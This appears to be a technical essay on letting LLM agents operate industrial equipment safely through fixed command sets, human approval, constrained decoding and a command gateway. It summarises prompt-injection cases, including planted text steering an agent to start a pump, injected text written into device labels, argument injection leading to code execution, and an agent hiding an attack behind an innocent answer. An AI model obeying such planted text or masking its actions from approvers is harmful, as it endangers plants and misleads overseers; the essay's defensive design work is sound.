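Most of the mistakes were lost minus signs. For example, when asked to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 increased it by 10. In three cases a model made the same tool call twice, and in one of them it added 40 to the speed instead of 20. In that case the model also wrote "Done" twice into a text field, which did no harm because, unlike repeating an adjustment, writing a fixed value again changes nothing.

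A fixed command set would have let most of these errors through. "Increase the speed by 10" has the same form as "reduce the speed by 10", and the result may well be within the permitted range. The failure rate of 2 to 10% came from commands that imitated an honest operator, not an attacker. The figures are rough because each model was tested on only 50 commands, but they give an owner reason to consider what a reversed sign would do before letting an agent act without approval.

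The scoring favoured acting over asking. Hofmann and colleagues counted it as an error when GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its interpretation of one command. Although a needless question is a nuisance in a speech interface, a plant owner may want the agent to ask. Misra and colleagues would accept a request to verify as a valid action when the evidence is poor.

Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a real machine, where a robot arm sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of cable. A small model on local hardware received spoken requests such as "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed". It raised the speed variable and then wrote "Apply Coating" into a separate action variable, which the PLC recognised as a defined sequence. The model could read a stored minimum and maximum for each process setting.

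This evidence comes from a running machine, but it supports only a narrow claim. The paper gives no error rate for the spray-coating machine, reports no test against injected text, and mentions human approval only as a possible addition. A person also requested every action and could watch the result. An agent that read maintenance notes overnight and adjusted the machine unprompted would lack both safeguards. Hofmann and colleagues list such closed-loop systems as future work.

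Work from 2026 points towards more autonomy but provides little evidence of how well it works in service. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes machines that expose their functions as separate "skills", which an agent can call as typed OPC UA methods. This interface restricts the agent more than a text variable does, but a design like this does not show how often the agent calls the wrong skill.

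Statements about adoption need similar care. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports the US National Security Agency's view that organisations are increasingly integrating AI into OT. "AI" in such statements can include predictive models, some of which have monitored industrial equipment for years without sending it a command. The May guidance likewise describes agents as supporting mission-critical work in infrastructure, but its own scenarios concern procurement, customer support and software patches. Although Jones and colleagues are interested in faster grid decisions, they cite cross-sector data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI investments. None of these sources shows an LLM agent operating a live grid or railway. An owner who reads that a competitor has "deployed an agent" should find out whether it writes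 to live equipment, who approves its commands and how long it has run.

### What an approver needs to see

Asking a person to approve each command seems a natural compromise, and the agencies rely on it heavily. Whether it works depends largely on what that person sees on the screen.

Suppose an attacker plants a sentence that makes the agent propose "start pump 2" and describe it as a routine display test. An approver who reads this description is reading text that the attacker influenced. The competition described earlier showed that an agent can carry out an attack and still give an innocent-looking answer, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the command is harmless.

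Code outside the model should instead build the request from the typed command. For a setpoint change at the dairy, it would look up the tag's ordinary name, fetch the current reading directly from the SCADA system and display something like "Tank 2 setpoint: change from 60 to 68 °C. Water now at 59.8 °C. Permitted range 50 to 70 °C." The model's reasons can appear below, clearly marked as the model's, or stay hidden until the approver asks for them. This also makes a lost minus sign easier to catch, since the operator sees that the speed will go up when she wanted it to go down.

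A person's approval should cover one exact command and expire after a short time, as with select-before-operate in substations. Otherwise, the agent could change the value after the person approves it, or the plant's condition could change while the request waits, and the command would run with a value or in conditions the person hadn't approved.

Even with an accurate screen, the approver needs to know the stage of the batch and the level in the receiving tank to decide whether pump 2 should start. She needs to get this information from somewhere other than the agent, because if she has only the agent's account of the plant, she can do little more than agree with it. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

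The operator who approves the agent's requests also needs time to check each one. An agent that sends a request every two minutes produces 240 in an eight-hour shift, and an operator is unlikely to check the batch stage every time. In the WinCC demonstration, the fictional engineer had already clicked "always accept". An attacker might also exploit the volume by prompting the agent to send many harmless requests before a harmful one.

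The evidence on this kind of fatigue in control rooms is still mostly indirect. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further mistakes. They also warn that staff can rely on the system so much that they overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Misra and colleagues add that a confident but wrong recommendation can encourage people to defer to the machine. They acknowledge that their benchmark only partly captures such effects, and that measuring them requires studies with real operators. None of these sources gives a rate at which tired operators approve bad commands, so an owner should not assume it is low.

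The remedy is to send fewer requests. Some tasks can drop to the advisory level, where the operator acts when she sees fit. Small, reversible tasks can move to the autonomous level, within limits that a program enforces. This second change saves human attention for the commands that need it, which is probably the best argument for bounded action. The remaining requests should arrive early enough for the operator to look into them, and any that go unanswered should count as refused. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise prioritizing the review of actions that a person denied. Several refused requests to start the same pump might be the first visible sign that someone has planted an instruction.

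### Legal duties in the EU

The American and allied guidance is voluntary, but the EU will legally require human oversight for some of these systems. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its requirements include risk management, logging, and oversight by people who can override or stop the system and who know that they may tend to rely on it too much.

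These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Whether an agent that adjusts setpoints counts as a safety component will depend on its role and on what could happen if it failed, so the answer might differ between two plants that use the same software.

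### Matching authority to the task

How much the agent may do alone depends largely on the consequence of a wrong command and the time available to decide. If the plant must respond within seconds, a human approver is too slow and an LLM may be too, so conventional automation should handle the task. If there are hours to decide, there is little reason to leave people out of the decision. Autonomy makes most sense for frequent, small corrections that an operator can undo. The table applies these criteria to some examples, but a plant's own hazard analysis may call for giving the agent less authority than the table suggests.

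| Task | Consequence of an error | Time available | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the night's alarms for the next shift | Staff overlook a fault, but no equipment moves | Hours | Advisory, with read-only access |
| Suggest why a tank is heating slowly | A wasted inspection or a delayed repair | Minutes to hours | Advisory |
| Adjust heating water by 1 °C within a tested range | Wasted steam or slower heating, which an operator can reverse | Minutes | Constrained autonomous, after a period of supervised use |
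| Start a pump during a batch | A spill or a spoiled batch | Minutes | Supervised |
| Open a breaker for planned work | Customers lose power, or a crew is in danger | Hours | Advisory; an operator follows the normal switching procedure |
| Restart equipment after a safety trip | Injury or serious damage | Minutes to hours | Advisory at most; qualified staff make the decision |
| Confirm that a track is free | A collision | Seconds to minutes | None; the confirmation must come from someone who can see the track or from approved detection equipment |
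| Relieve dangerous pressure in a vessel | An explosion | Seconds or less | None; the safety instrumented system acts |

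## Writing the command set

Only tasks at the supervised or constrained autonomous level need commands. The designer turns these tasks into verbs, decides which equipment, numbers and reasons each verb can take, and adds commands for declining to act. An invented example is a tank for mixing sugar syrup, with an inlet valve, an outlet valve, a mixer and a heating jacket. A PLC controls the heating, and the agent may send commands on its own, within limits.

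### From tasks to verbs

The list of tasks should come from the plant's procedures and shift records. The PLC's tag list is a poor starting point because it includes every value that somebody could change, most of which operators never touch. Suppose the records show that operators fill the tank, change the mixer's speed, adjust the temperature and drain the finished batch. They also clean the tank, reset the mixer's motor after an overload and occasionally change an alarm limit. The owner has reserved these last three jobs for people, so the command set has no verbs for them.

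The remaining tasks need verbs at the right level of control. "Heat the syrup" could become "set the temperature target", which leaves the PLC in charge of the heater, or a pair of commands that switch the heater on and off. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey that compares similar designs, reports that a controller keeps its guarantees if the model only adjusts its parameters, and that designers can then explicitly bound the model's influence. Direct control by a model has no guarantees and, according to the survey, is suitable only rarely, for slow plants that tolerate delay. The temperature target is therefore the better verb for the tank. If the agent crashes, the PLC keeps the syrup at the last target, whereas a heater the agent had switched on would stay on until an interlock cut it off.

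A verb should also take the final value rather than the size of the change. Hofmann and colleagues note that if one command sets a motor's speed wrongly, a later command that adjusts the speed will also end at the wrong value. "Set the mixer to 200 rpm" ends at 200 whatever the earlier speed, even if the agent sends it five times. The drawback is that when somebody asks for "a bit faster", the agent has to know the current speed and calculate the new one.

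### Naming equipment and bounding numbers

Each name in the list should refer to one fixed piece of equipment. Industrial software often doesn't require this. AVEVA's *SignedWrite()* (2025) documents a function that operator screens use to write protected values. It includes a script that takes the letter A or B, looks up the tank name stored under that letter (Tank 1 for A, Tank 5 for B), and writes to that tank. Anyone who can edit the stored names can make A mean a different tank, and the command will still look the same to a reviewer. For the syrup tank, "inlet valve" should therefore stand for one address that only an engineer can change.

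Each number in a command needs a minimum, a maximum, a unit and a step size. The range should cover only what the agent's tasks require, which is usually less than the equipment can do. If a mixer can reach 600 rpm but no recipe uses more than 400, the agent's maximum should be 400 rpm.

Units are easy to overlook because a number in the wrong unit can still be in range. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) presents a message format for letting models control small devices, in which each number has a declared unit that the model can see. In Yang's example, a model asked to raise the temperature to 72 sends 72 to a device that expects degrees Celsius. The syrup tank would reject 72 if it accepts temperatures only in steps of 5. But an operator who thinks in Fahrenheit and asks for 70, which is about 21 °C, could end up with syrup at 70 °C, and a range check would not catch the error. Putting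 the unit in the command's name, as in "set temperature in °C", gives the model a chance to convert the number or ask.

Yang tested the format on a smart lamp with three tools, which set its brightness, changed its label and rebooted it. Five models received adversarial prompts and made 675 tool calls. The format's checks rejected only 11% of the calls that followed requests for out-of-range values, because the models had usually corrected the value themselves. When asked for a brightness of 200, they mostly sent 100. This is convenient in a lamp, but an operator who asks for 95 °C and gets 80 without being told may lose the batch. The agent's instructions should tell it to escalate any request it cannot meet exactly, and the program that checks its commands should reject an illegal value rather than round it.

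### Reason codes in place of comments

Operators often explain a change in a comment box, but an attacker can exploit that free-text field when an agent fills it in. Of the 160 calls that Yang's models made after prompt injection, 153 put the attacker's text into the lamp's label and 7 rebooted the lamp. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because some of the attacks targeted the label and the models all came from four Chinese vendors. Limits on the label's length and characters still let 35 of the 153 through. Making the models choose the label from a closed list would have kept the attacker's text out.

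A reason code is an entry in a predefined list. AVEVA's function has a similar option for human operators, a setting called "PredefinedOnly" that disables the comment box and leaves a list of at most 20 comments, each up to 200 characters long. The event log records the chosen comment with the names of the person who signed the change and anyone who verified it. The software can also load the comments from a stored array, but an agent's list should be a constant, because anyone able to edit the array could put free text back into the log.

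The syrup tank's agent might have eight codes:

1. A sensor reading is missing or has stopped changing.
2. Two sensors disagree.
3. The temperature is not approaching its target.
4. The level does not match the valve positions.
5. A valve or the mixer has not responded to a command.
6. A request is outside the permitted values.
7. A request conflicts with the batch procedure.
8. None of these reasons fits.

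Codes 1 to 7 describe things that an operator can check. A code such as "blocked pipe" would require the agent to guess the cause, and a wrong guess could send the operator to the wrong place. The agent can use code 8 when none of the other reasons fits, instead of choosing the nearest wrong one. The operator's screen can show the stored sentence with current readings directly from the SCADA system. These readings replace much of the detail lost by removing the comment box.

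### Hold and escalate

An agent that can only choose among actions has no proper way to express doubt. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether four fairly small models would allow or deny a command in 50 combinations of a command and a machine's condition. The right answer often depended on the condition. For example, opening a mixing tank's inlet valve was acceptable when the tank was 50% full but not at 96%. When the models had the rules but not the machine's condition, two of them often gave no usable verdict, one in 15 of the 50 cases and the other in 37. Some replies noted that values were missing, and in some of those the model then assumed values and carried on.

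The prompt offered no option to defer, and the counts include badly formatted replies, so they don't measure caution. Taukoor and colleagues nevertheless recommend that a deployed interface should let the model defer, then pass the decision to a safety check that has the missing data. In a command set, "hold" and "escalate" serve this purpose.

"Hold" needs a precise definition because the plant keeps running when the agent does nothing. If the agent holds while the inlet valve is open, syrup keeps flowing in until an interlock closes the valve. The designer could require the PLC to end every filling at a set level, or define "hold" so that it also closes the inlet. In the second case, "hold" is an action and needs the same review as the other commands.

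Software outside the model can decide when to escalate. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes a system with two gates that can make it abstain, one before the model runs and one after it replies. At the syrup tank, a program could call the operator as soon as the level sensor failed, without input from the agent.

The finished set looks like this:

| Command | Permitted values | Messages |
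|---|---|---|
| Open or close a valve | Inlet or outlet | 4 |
| Set the mixer speed | 0 to 400 rpm in steps of 50 | 9 |
| Set the temperature target | 20 to 80 °C in steps of 5 | 13 |
| Hold | None | 1 |
| Escalate | One of eight reason codes | 8 |
| Total | | 35 |

### Why "write any tag" defeats the purpose

A developer could avoid most of this work by giving the agent one command, "write a value to a tag". Both of its parameters have a type, and it has no comment field. The tool that started the simulated pump in the WinCC experiment worked this way.

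*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that connects AI assistants to industrial protocols and includes tools for writing Modbus registers. The software validates addresses, rejects values too large for a register, and has a single switch that disables all writes. The simulated plant has 100 writable registers, including those for valve position, heater power, fan speed and conveyor speed. The value check accepts any whole number from 0 to 65,535 for each register, so there are about 6.6 million possible messages for writing a single register. Xavier and colleagues tested the software only on simulated equipment. They warn that prompt injection could trigger unintended writes and recommend human approval for safety-critical ones.

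The range check on a generic write command is wide because the same field holds a valve position in one message and a heater's power in the next, and no single limit suits both. The command also covers tags that nobody meant the agent to write to, such as alarm limits. When an engineer adds a tag for a new pump, the agent may be able to write to it the same day without anyone reviewing the change.

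OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, gives the same advice for LLM applications in general. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends avoiding open-ended tools. If an agent needs to write a file, for example, developers should build a tool that only writes that file instead of letting the agent run any shell command. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, is third in the 2026 edition.

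A generic write command can still exist behind the command set, because some program has to translate "set the mixer to 200 rpm" into a register write. The agent doesn't need access to that step. If a designer restricts "write any tag" to a short list of tags, each with its own range, unit and step size, the result is also a fixed command set.

### What the count tells the designer

A choice among 35 equally available messages carries log₂ 35, or about 5.1, bits of information. A text field with room for 200 characters, each chosen from 95 printable ones, carries 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits. An agent could still send a hidden message by varying its commands, but it would need about 256 commands to convey as much information as one full text field, and many of those would visibly change the tank's settings or call an operator.

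The more practical benefit is that people can review all 35 messages by hand. For each one, an engineer who knows the tank can ask what would happen if the agent sent it at the worst moment. "Open the outlet valve" might pour an unfinished batch into the packing line. "Set the temperature to 80 °C" might scorch a nearly empty tank. This review could take an afternoon, and a text field can't be reviewed in a comparable way.

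The number of possible messages shows whether a complete review is feasible, but it does not measure danger. A lamp with a thousand brightness levels has far more messages than the syrup tank and can do much less harm. A generic Modbus write to any of 65,536 registers carries only 32 bits, a small fraction of what the text field carries, but it could change any setting in a plant. Reviewers still have to find the dangerous messages.

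It also covers only one message at a time. With 35 possible messages, a series of ten can form 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, sequences. Checking all of them at one per second would take about 87 million years.

Many of those sequences leave the tank with the same settings, so there are fewer cases to check. Two valves that are each open or closed, nine speeds and thirteen temperatures give 2 × 2 × 9 × 13 = 468 combinations, few enough to list in a spreadsheet. In 117 of them both valves are open, so fresh ingredients could run straight through to the outlet, and the designer might forbid them all. But the spreadsheet doesn't include time. Opening the inlet for a minute gives the same settings as opening it for an hour, but a very different level, so the designer also needs to add checks against the tank's measured state and limits on sequences.

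### Step sizes, procedures and operating modes

With steps of 1 rpm and 0.1 °C, the set would grow from 35 to 1,015 messages, or about 10 bits each, and the 468 combinations would become nearly a million. The most extreme commands would stay the same, because the agent could already ask for 400 rpm and 80 °C. Finer steps make the set harder to review without necessarily making it more dangerous. Engineers can often judge a range by its two ends, but some equipment has problems at settings in between. If the mixer's shaft vibrates at around 250 rpm, the designer of the coarse list can leave that speed out.

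Coarse steps can hurt the product. If a syrup needs 62 °C, an agent that can only choose 60 or 65 may keep switching between them. Steps don't have to be equal, though. A list of the temperatures the recipes use may be shorter and more useful than an even scale.

Another choice is whether a command stands for one action or a whole procedure. Draining the tank properly might mean closing the inlet, stopping the mixer and opening the outlet, in that order. An agent that has to send three separate commands could mix up the order or stop halfway. With a single "drain" command, the PLC runs a sequence that engineers wrote and tested. Yang acknowledges that the lamp protocol lacks such combined operations across several devices, such as one that turns off every light in a house and locks the front door.

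A procedure also does more harm if the agent starts it at the wrong time, and the agent cannot adapt it to an unusual batch. Each procedure needs its own conditions for starting and a safe way to stop partway through. For the syrup tank, "drain" makes a good single command because the order of its steps matters, while mixer speed and temperature can probably stay separate commands.

In an intermediate design, the model chooses the actions and ordinary code combines them. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed catalogue of ten security measures for networked devices. Each entry lists what the measure requires, the computing resources it uses and when it should be reversed, and a separate table lists which measures conflict. The model proposes candidates, and fixed code selects a compatible group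 and puts it in order. The catalogue doesn't control a plant, but the same kinds of records would be just as useful for valves and mixers.

The designer can also give each operating mode its own list:

| Mode | Commands besides hold and escalate | Messages, including hold and escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | Open or close the inlet | 11 |
| Mixing | Set the speed or temperature | 31 |
| Draining | Open or close the outlet, stop the mixer | 12 |

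If each mode has its own command list, the agent cannot open the outlet while the tank is filling, whatever it has read. The mode must come from the PLC's record of the batch, not from the agent. Separate lists take more upkeep, with 54 entries across the three modes instead of 35, and a mistake in one list can remove a command when the agent needs it. The permission system must also be fine-grained enough to enforce the differences between modes. Yang's permissions cover groups of commands for a limited time but cannot yet restrict particular values, so a lower temperature limit in one mode would need a separate check.

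For a tank with three clear stages, a separate command list for each stage seems worth the effort. If operators often move back and forth between stages, a single list with good state checks may be easier to keep correct.

### Events that the list does not cover

Eventually, something will happen that the designer did not foresee. Suppose a new batch of sugar makes the syrup foam, so the level reading climbs although the inlet is closed. An experienced operator would slow the mixer and add antifoam by hand. The LLM agent can slow the mixer, but it has no command for adding antifoam.

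The agent can escalate with code 4, since the level does not match the valve positions. The operator sees the readings, goes to the tank and can use anything in the plant, including equipment that no command covers. But escalation takes time, and the delay may be long on a night shift with one operator and several alarms. The designer therefore has to work out how long the tank can safely be left in each mode, and what should happen if nobody answers in that time.

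A pre-approved emergency set can cover part of that gap. It is a short list of responses that engineers have already checked, such as "close both valves and set the mixer to 100 rpm", and it normally stays inactive. An operator or a measured condition, such as a level above 90%, should activate it, not the agent's own report of an emergency. An approved response can still be wrong for the event. For example, slowing the mixer may let sugar settle and burn on the heated wall. The set also helps only with emergencies that somebody foresaw, and the safety instrumented system should handle the fastest and most dangerous of those.

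The third option is a free-text exception, a field where the agent describes the problem and proposes an action in its own words. This is the most flexible option, and railways and aviation keep free text for similar reasons. But if a program acts on the text, the agent again has a channel of up to 1,314 bits to the equipment, and the work on the other 35 messages protects very little. If only a person reads the text, an attacker who has steered the agent can still write to a worried operator during an unusual event and suggest opening a valve by hand.

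The agent should therefore escalate to a person by default, with a set of emergency commands for the few known hazards that cannot wait for a person but don't need a safety system. The command set should not make an exception for free text. An operator who wants the agent's account of events can ask for it in a separate window that has no connection to the equipment.

A fallback can also become the normal result. In the security system that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, fixed checks rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another. After a rejection, the system fell back to a minimal baseline, such as limiting the rate of traffic. They interpret the rejections as successful enforcement, but their breakdown of the reasons accounts for only 22 rejections in the first run, so it is hard to tell whether the plans were unsafe or the checks too strict. If the syrup tank's agent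 held or escalated 99 times out of 100, it would be safe but nearly useless, and the operators would soon ask for more commands.

### How exceptions accumulate

Those requests will mostly be reasonable. One product needs 85 °C, so an engineer raises the limit. The laboratory wants samples during mixing, so somebody adds "open the outlet" to the mixing list. Someone else adds a comment field for a two-week trial and forgets to remove it. After two years of such changes, the agent may have a command set that nobody would have approved as a whole.

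The work of reviewing the set also grows faster than the set, because a command's safety can depend on the command before it. A set of 35 messages has 1,225 ordered pairs, and adding one more message adds 71 pairs. "Open the outlet" may be harmless during mixing at 40 °C but dangerous after a command that raised the target to 85 °C. The person who approved the higher temperature may not have known that the outlet is opened to take samples.

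Additions therefore need change control. Plants already do this through management of change, a formal process in which engineers review a modification before anyone makes it. Misra and colleagues list it among the steps that remain necessary however well a model scores on their benchmark. They also want people to review the plant-specific rules behind the benchmark, with a traceable source and rationale for each rule. Each entry in a command set needs the same review and record, because it is an engineering judgement about what the agent may do to the plant.

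A request for a new command should state which event the current set could not handle, how often it occurred and why escalation was not good enough. Counting the agent's escalations by reason code helps find gaps, and frequent use of code 8 suggests that the set is too small. But an attacker who can steer the agent can also inflate these counts, so the request should also rely on the plant's own records.

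The reviewers then check the new command against the existing ones in every mode and repeat the earlier tests. Repeating the same tests helps show what a change did. In Yang's project, an early run of 295 calls showed that the protocol could not limit the length or content of text, and it rejected only 30% of the injection attempts. Yang added both limits in 12 lines of code and ran the same calls again, and the protocol rejected 50%. Because the calls were identical, the improvement must have come from the new limits.

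Removing commands needs as much attention as adding them. OWASP describes a tool that developers tried and replaced but left available to the agent. Temporary commands should expire on a set date unless somebody renews them. A fixed maximum can also help. AVEVA's limit of 20 comments, for example, means that adding an entry to a full list requires removing another.

Each approved version of the command set should have a number, and the agent and the program that checks its commands should both use the same version. If engineers remove "open the outlet" from the agent's instructions but not from the checking program, an attacker who plants a sentence naming that command in the agent's input could still cause the agent to issue it, and the program would allow it.

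## Enforcing the command set outside the model

A designer can enforce a command set in three places. In the prompt, the designer can instruct the model to use only the listed commands. The software that runs the model can block any other output as the model generates it, a technique called constrained decoding. A command gateway, a program outside the model, can parse each finished command and forward only valid ones. A plant can use all three, but the first two depend on the model or its host computer behaving as expected, so the gateway must be able to block invalid commands without them.

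### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the list of allowed commands in the system prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. The model needs the list there anyway to choose sensibly. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that prompting and further training only change the probabilities of tokens, so a forbidden command becomes less likely but stays possible. Text planted in the agent's input can change the same probabilities. The warning in the tool's description did not stop any of the models in veganmosfet's second experiment.

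Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, an account of a survey on agents in network and IT operations, calls this a confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate privileges. An attacker may have influenced the tickets, chat messages and logs that the agent reads, and any of these can weaken the effect of a rule in the prompt.

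### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs it picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick:

1. The software tracks how far the text so far has got through the grammar of permitted commands.
2. It finds every token that could come next in a permitted command.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This filter is called a mask.
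4. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token from the new distribution and repeats the process until the command is complete.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is:

q(v) = p(v) / α if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

Here α is the sum of p(w) over every token w in A.

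Suppose the dairy's agent is about to begin a command, and the model gives "start" a probability of 0.5, "stop" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.2. No permitted command begins with "perhaps", so the mask removes it. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.8, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for "start" and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for "stop".

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that any output completed this way belongs to the grammar. But if the model reaches a length limit halfway through a command, it leaves a fragment that another program must reject. *Decode-Time Grammars* adds that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the model finishes or whether the output makes sense. For example, the dairy's grammar allows "Start pump 2" at every stage of the batch, including stages when the pump shouldn't start.

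*Decode-Time Grammars* also gives a measure, in bits, of how much freedom a mask leaves: the sum of log₂ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A free-text field scores far higher than a short list, so the measure could help a designer find a free-text field left in by mistake.

### Masking without a hold command

Now suppose the designer left "hold" and "escalate" off the list. The agent reads a note with a suspicious request to start the pump, and the model is about to refuse in plain words, beginning with "Sorry":

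| Next token | Model's own probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1.5% | 75% |
| stop | 0.5% | 25% |
| Sorry | 98% | 0% |

The model would have refused 98 times in 100 without the mask. The mask forces the agent to send a command, which starts the pump three times in four. Rescaling the probabilities preserves the ratio between "start" and "stop" but removes any indication of how unlikely both were.

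*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) analyses this effect in general. The distortion at each step is log(1/α), where α is the probability the model assigned to allowed tokens before the constraint was applied. That is about 0.3 bits in the first dairy example, where α was 0.8, and 5.6 bits in the second, where it was 0.02. In the paper's toy example, the grammar allows about 1% of the vocabulary, and α is near zero for the first few tokens.

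A program could monitor α and alert an operator when it falls very low, but this would cause false alarms, because α can be low when the model was only about to answer in prose as well as when it was about to refuse. In the paper's example, α is low because the model would have written a sentence such as "The answer is 14", but the grammar required an opening bracket.

Adding "hold" to the grammar is necessary but may not be enough if the prompt doesn't explain when to use it. Masking shares the refusal's probability among all the allowed tokens in proportion to what they already had. If the model gives "hold" a probability of only 0.5% because the prompt doesn't explain it, masking raises that to 20%, and "start" still gets 60%. If the prompt does explain it and the model gives "hold" 90%, the agent will hold about 98% of the time.

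Masking causes a second distortion because it works one token at a time. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of beginning with "start" and a 10% chance of beginning with "hold". After "start pump", it almost always continues with 9, a pump that is not on the list, and only once in a hundred times with 2. The mask allows "start" because "start pump 2" is a permitted command, but then removes the 9. The agent therefore starts pump 2 in 90% of cases, although without the mask the model would produce that command less than 1% of the time.

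*Attention Meets Reachability* describes the correct calculation, which weights each token by the chance that the model would then complete a permitted output. For the dairy, that gives 92% for "hold" and 8% for "start pump 2". In a more abstract example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar allows 17 strings, and the model assigns them equal probability. Only one, 00000, begins with a zero, so masking produces it half the time instead of once in 17. With a list as short as the syrup tank's 35 messages, software could avoid this second distortion by calculating the model's probability for each complete message and choosing among those.

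*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that constraining the final answer generally improves it if the preceding reasoning is unchanged. The mask removes invalid answers and moves their probability to valid ones. This argument is persuasive for tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always among the options. But in a plant, an invalid request, such as one for pump 9, may mean that somebody has misread a drawing, and the right response is to stop and ask.

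As a precaution, a plant can let the model reason in ordinary text first and apply the mask only to the final command, provided that no program acts on the reasoning. It can also make the mask looser than the command set. If the mask enforces the general form of a command but allows any pump number, the agent can write "start pump 9" even when that command is outside the set, and the gateway can refuse it and record the attempt.

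Constrained decoding also runs on the computer that hosts the model, which may belong to an outside provider. The plant's engineers usually cannot inspect that computer, and an update could switch the mask off without anyone at the plant noticing.

### The command gateway

The survey that Help Net Security describes recommends a "propose-commit split". The model may look up evidence and draft a change, but a gate that it cannot bypass decides whether to apply the change. The survey presents this as an architectural principle and criticizes many claims about safe agents for lacking the evidence needed to test them, such as how often an agent's proposals violate the gate's rules.

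For a fixed command set, the gate is the command gateway. Suppose the agent proposes to set tank 2 to 65 °C. The gateway handles the proposal in this order:

1. It reads the whole message, up to a fixed maximum length, before acting on any part of it.
2. It compares the message with the grammar and rejects it if anything is unrecognised, such as an unknown command, an extra field or a stray character after the end.
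3. It keeps the parsed values, which are "set temperature", 2 and 65, and discards the original text.
4. It looks up tank 2 in its own table and builds a new message from the parsed values, for example a Modbus write of 650 to a particular register.
5. It sends the new message, logs it, and returns a code from a fixed list to the agent, such as "sent" or "rejected".

State checks and human approval belong between steps 3 and 4, when the gateway has the exact values but has not yet sent anything.

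The gateway should not repair a faulty message, because any repair is a guess at what the agent meant. As a separate precaution, it should build a new message from the values it checked instead of forwarding the original text, which the next program may read differently. For example, if a message contains the field "temperature" twice, with 65 and then 95, some programs use the first value and others the last. A gateway that checked the first value and forwarded the original text could approve 65 while the next program set 95.

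Numbers also need careful checking. Many programming languages have a special value called "not a number", for which every comparison with an ordinary number is false. So a check that rejects values below 50 or above 70 will let it through, while one that accepts only values from 50 to 70 will refuse it. The simplest solution is to allow only whole numbers written in digits.

The rule of parsing everything first comes from language-theoretic security (LangSec), which Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and other researchers developed in the early 2010s. LangSec treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language, and the code that receives input as a recogniser for that language. A program should establish that an entire input is valid before processing any of it. Many security holes come from programs that alternate between checking input and acting on it, so that a bad input has already had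 an effect when the program finds the fault.

LangSec has had a practical test in DNP3, a protocol used in power grids. In 2013 the engineers Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk reported that malformed messages could crash or freeze DNP3 products from many vendors. Bratus, Crain, Patterson and others later wrote a DNP3 parser that closely follows a formal grammar, and used it in a proxy that passes only messages matching the grammar. DNP3 is hard to parse because the valid contents of a message depend on its function code and on several counts and lengths. A plant's own command set can have a much simpler grammar, which might fit on a page.

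A DNP3 parser will still pass a valid command to open the wrong breaker, so the gateway needs to accept only the commands on the plant's own short list. Even then, it can confirm that a command is on the list but not that it is the right one to send.

Jamshidi and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantees of their system for choosing security measures depend on nobody having tampered with the selection code, the catalogue or the hardware. A command gateway depends on the same assumptions, so the agent must have no way to edit the gateway's program, tables or list.

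### Approved commands with unchecked arguments

A list of approved commands can fail even when a program outside the model enforces it. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, describes attacks on three popular but unnamed software agents. (RCE is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's computer.) Each agent could run certain shell commands without human approval because its developers considered those commands safe, but a single malicious prompt made it run other code.

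The first agent could run a programmer's tests without approval. The testing command has an option for running the tests through another program, and the researchers used it to start one that was not on the list. The second agent filtered out well-known dangerous options, but two of its approved commands accepted any argument. The researchers used one to write a file and the other to execute it.

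The third agent was closer to a gateway. For each tool, a handler checked the model's input and built the command. But the handler inserted the search term unchanged, and the search program treated terms of a certain form as options rather than text to search for. As a result, the search program ran the attacker's file, even though the model had requested an ordinary search and the handler had built an approved command.

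This is argument injection. It works because a string's meaning depends on the program that receives it, and that program may accept forms that the list's designer never considered. Trail of Bits doesn't expect filtering to keep up, since common tools have hundreds of options. It ranks handlers like the third agent's above plain lists of safe commands, and recommends strengthening these handlers with a separator, a marker after which the receiving program treats everything as data. It considers the most effective available defence to be sandboxing, which isolates the agent's operations from the rest of the computer.

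An enumerated parameter avoids the problem because the agent's text never reaches the receiving program. When the agent chooses tank 2, the gateway looks up 2 in its table and sends the address stored there. If the agent writes something that has no entry in the table, the gateway rejects the message. A bounded whole number is nearly as safe, provided that the gateway converts the agent's text to a number and writes that number out again.

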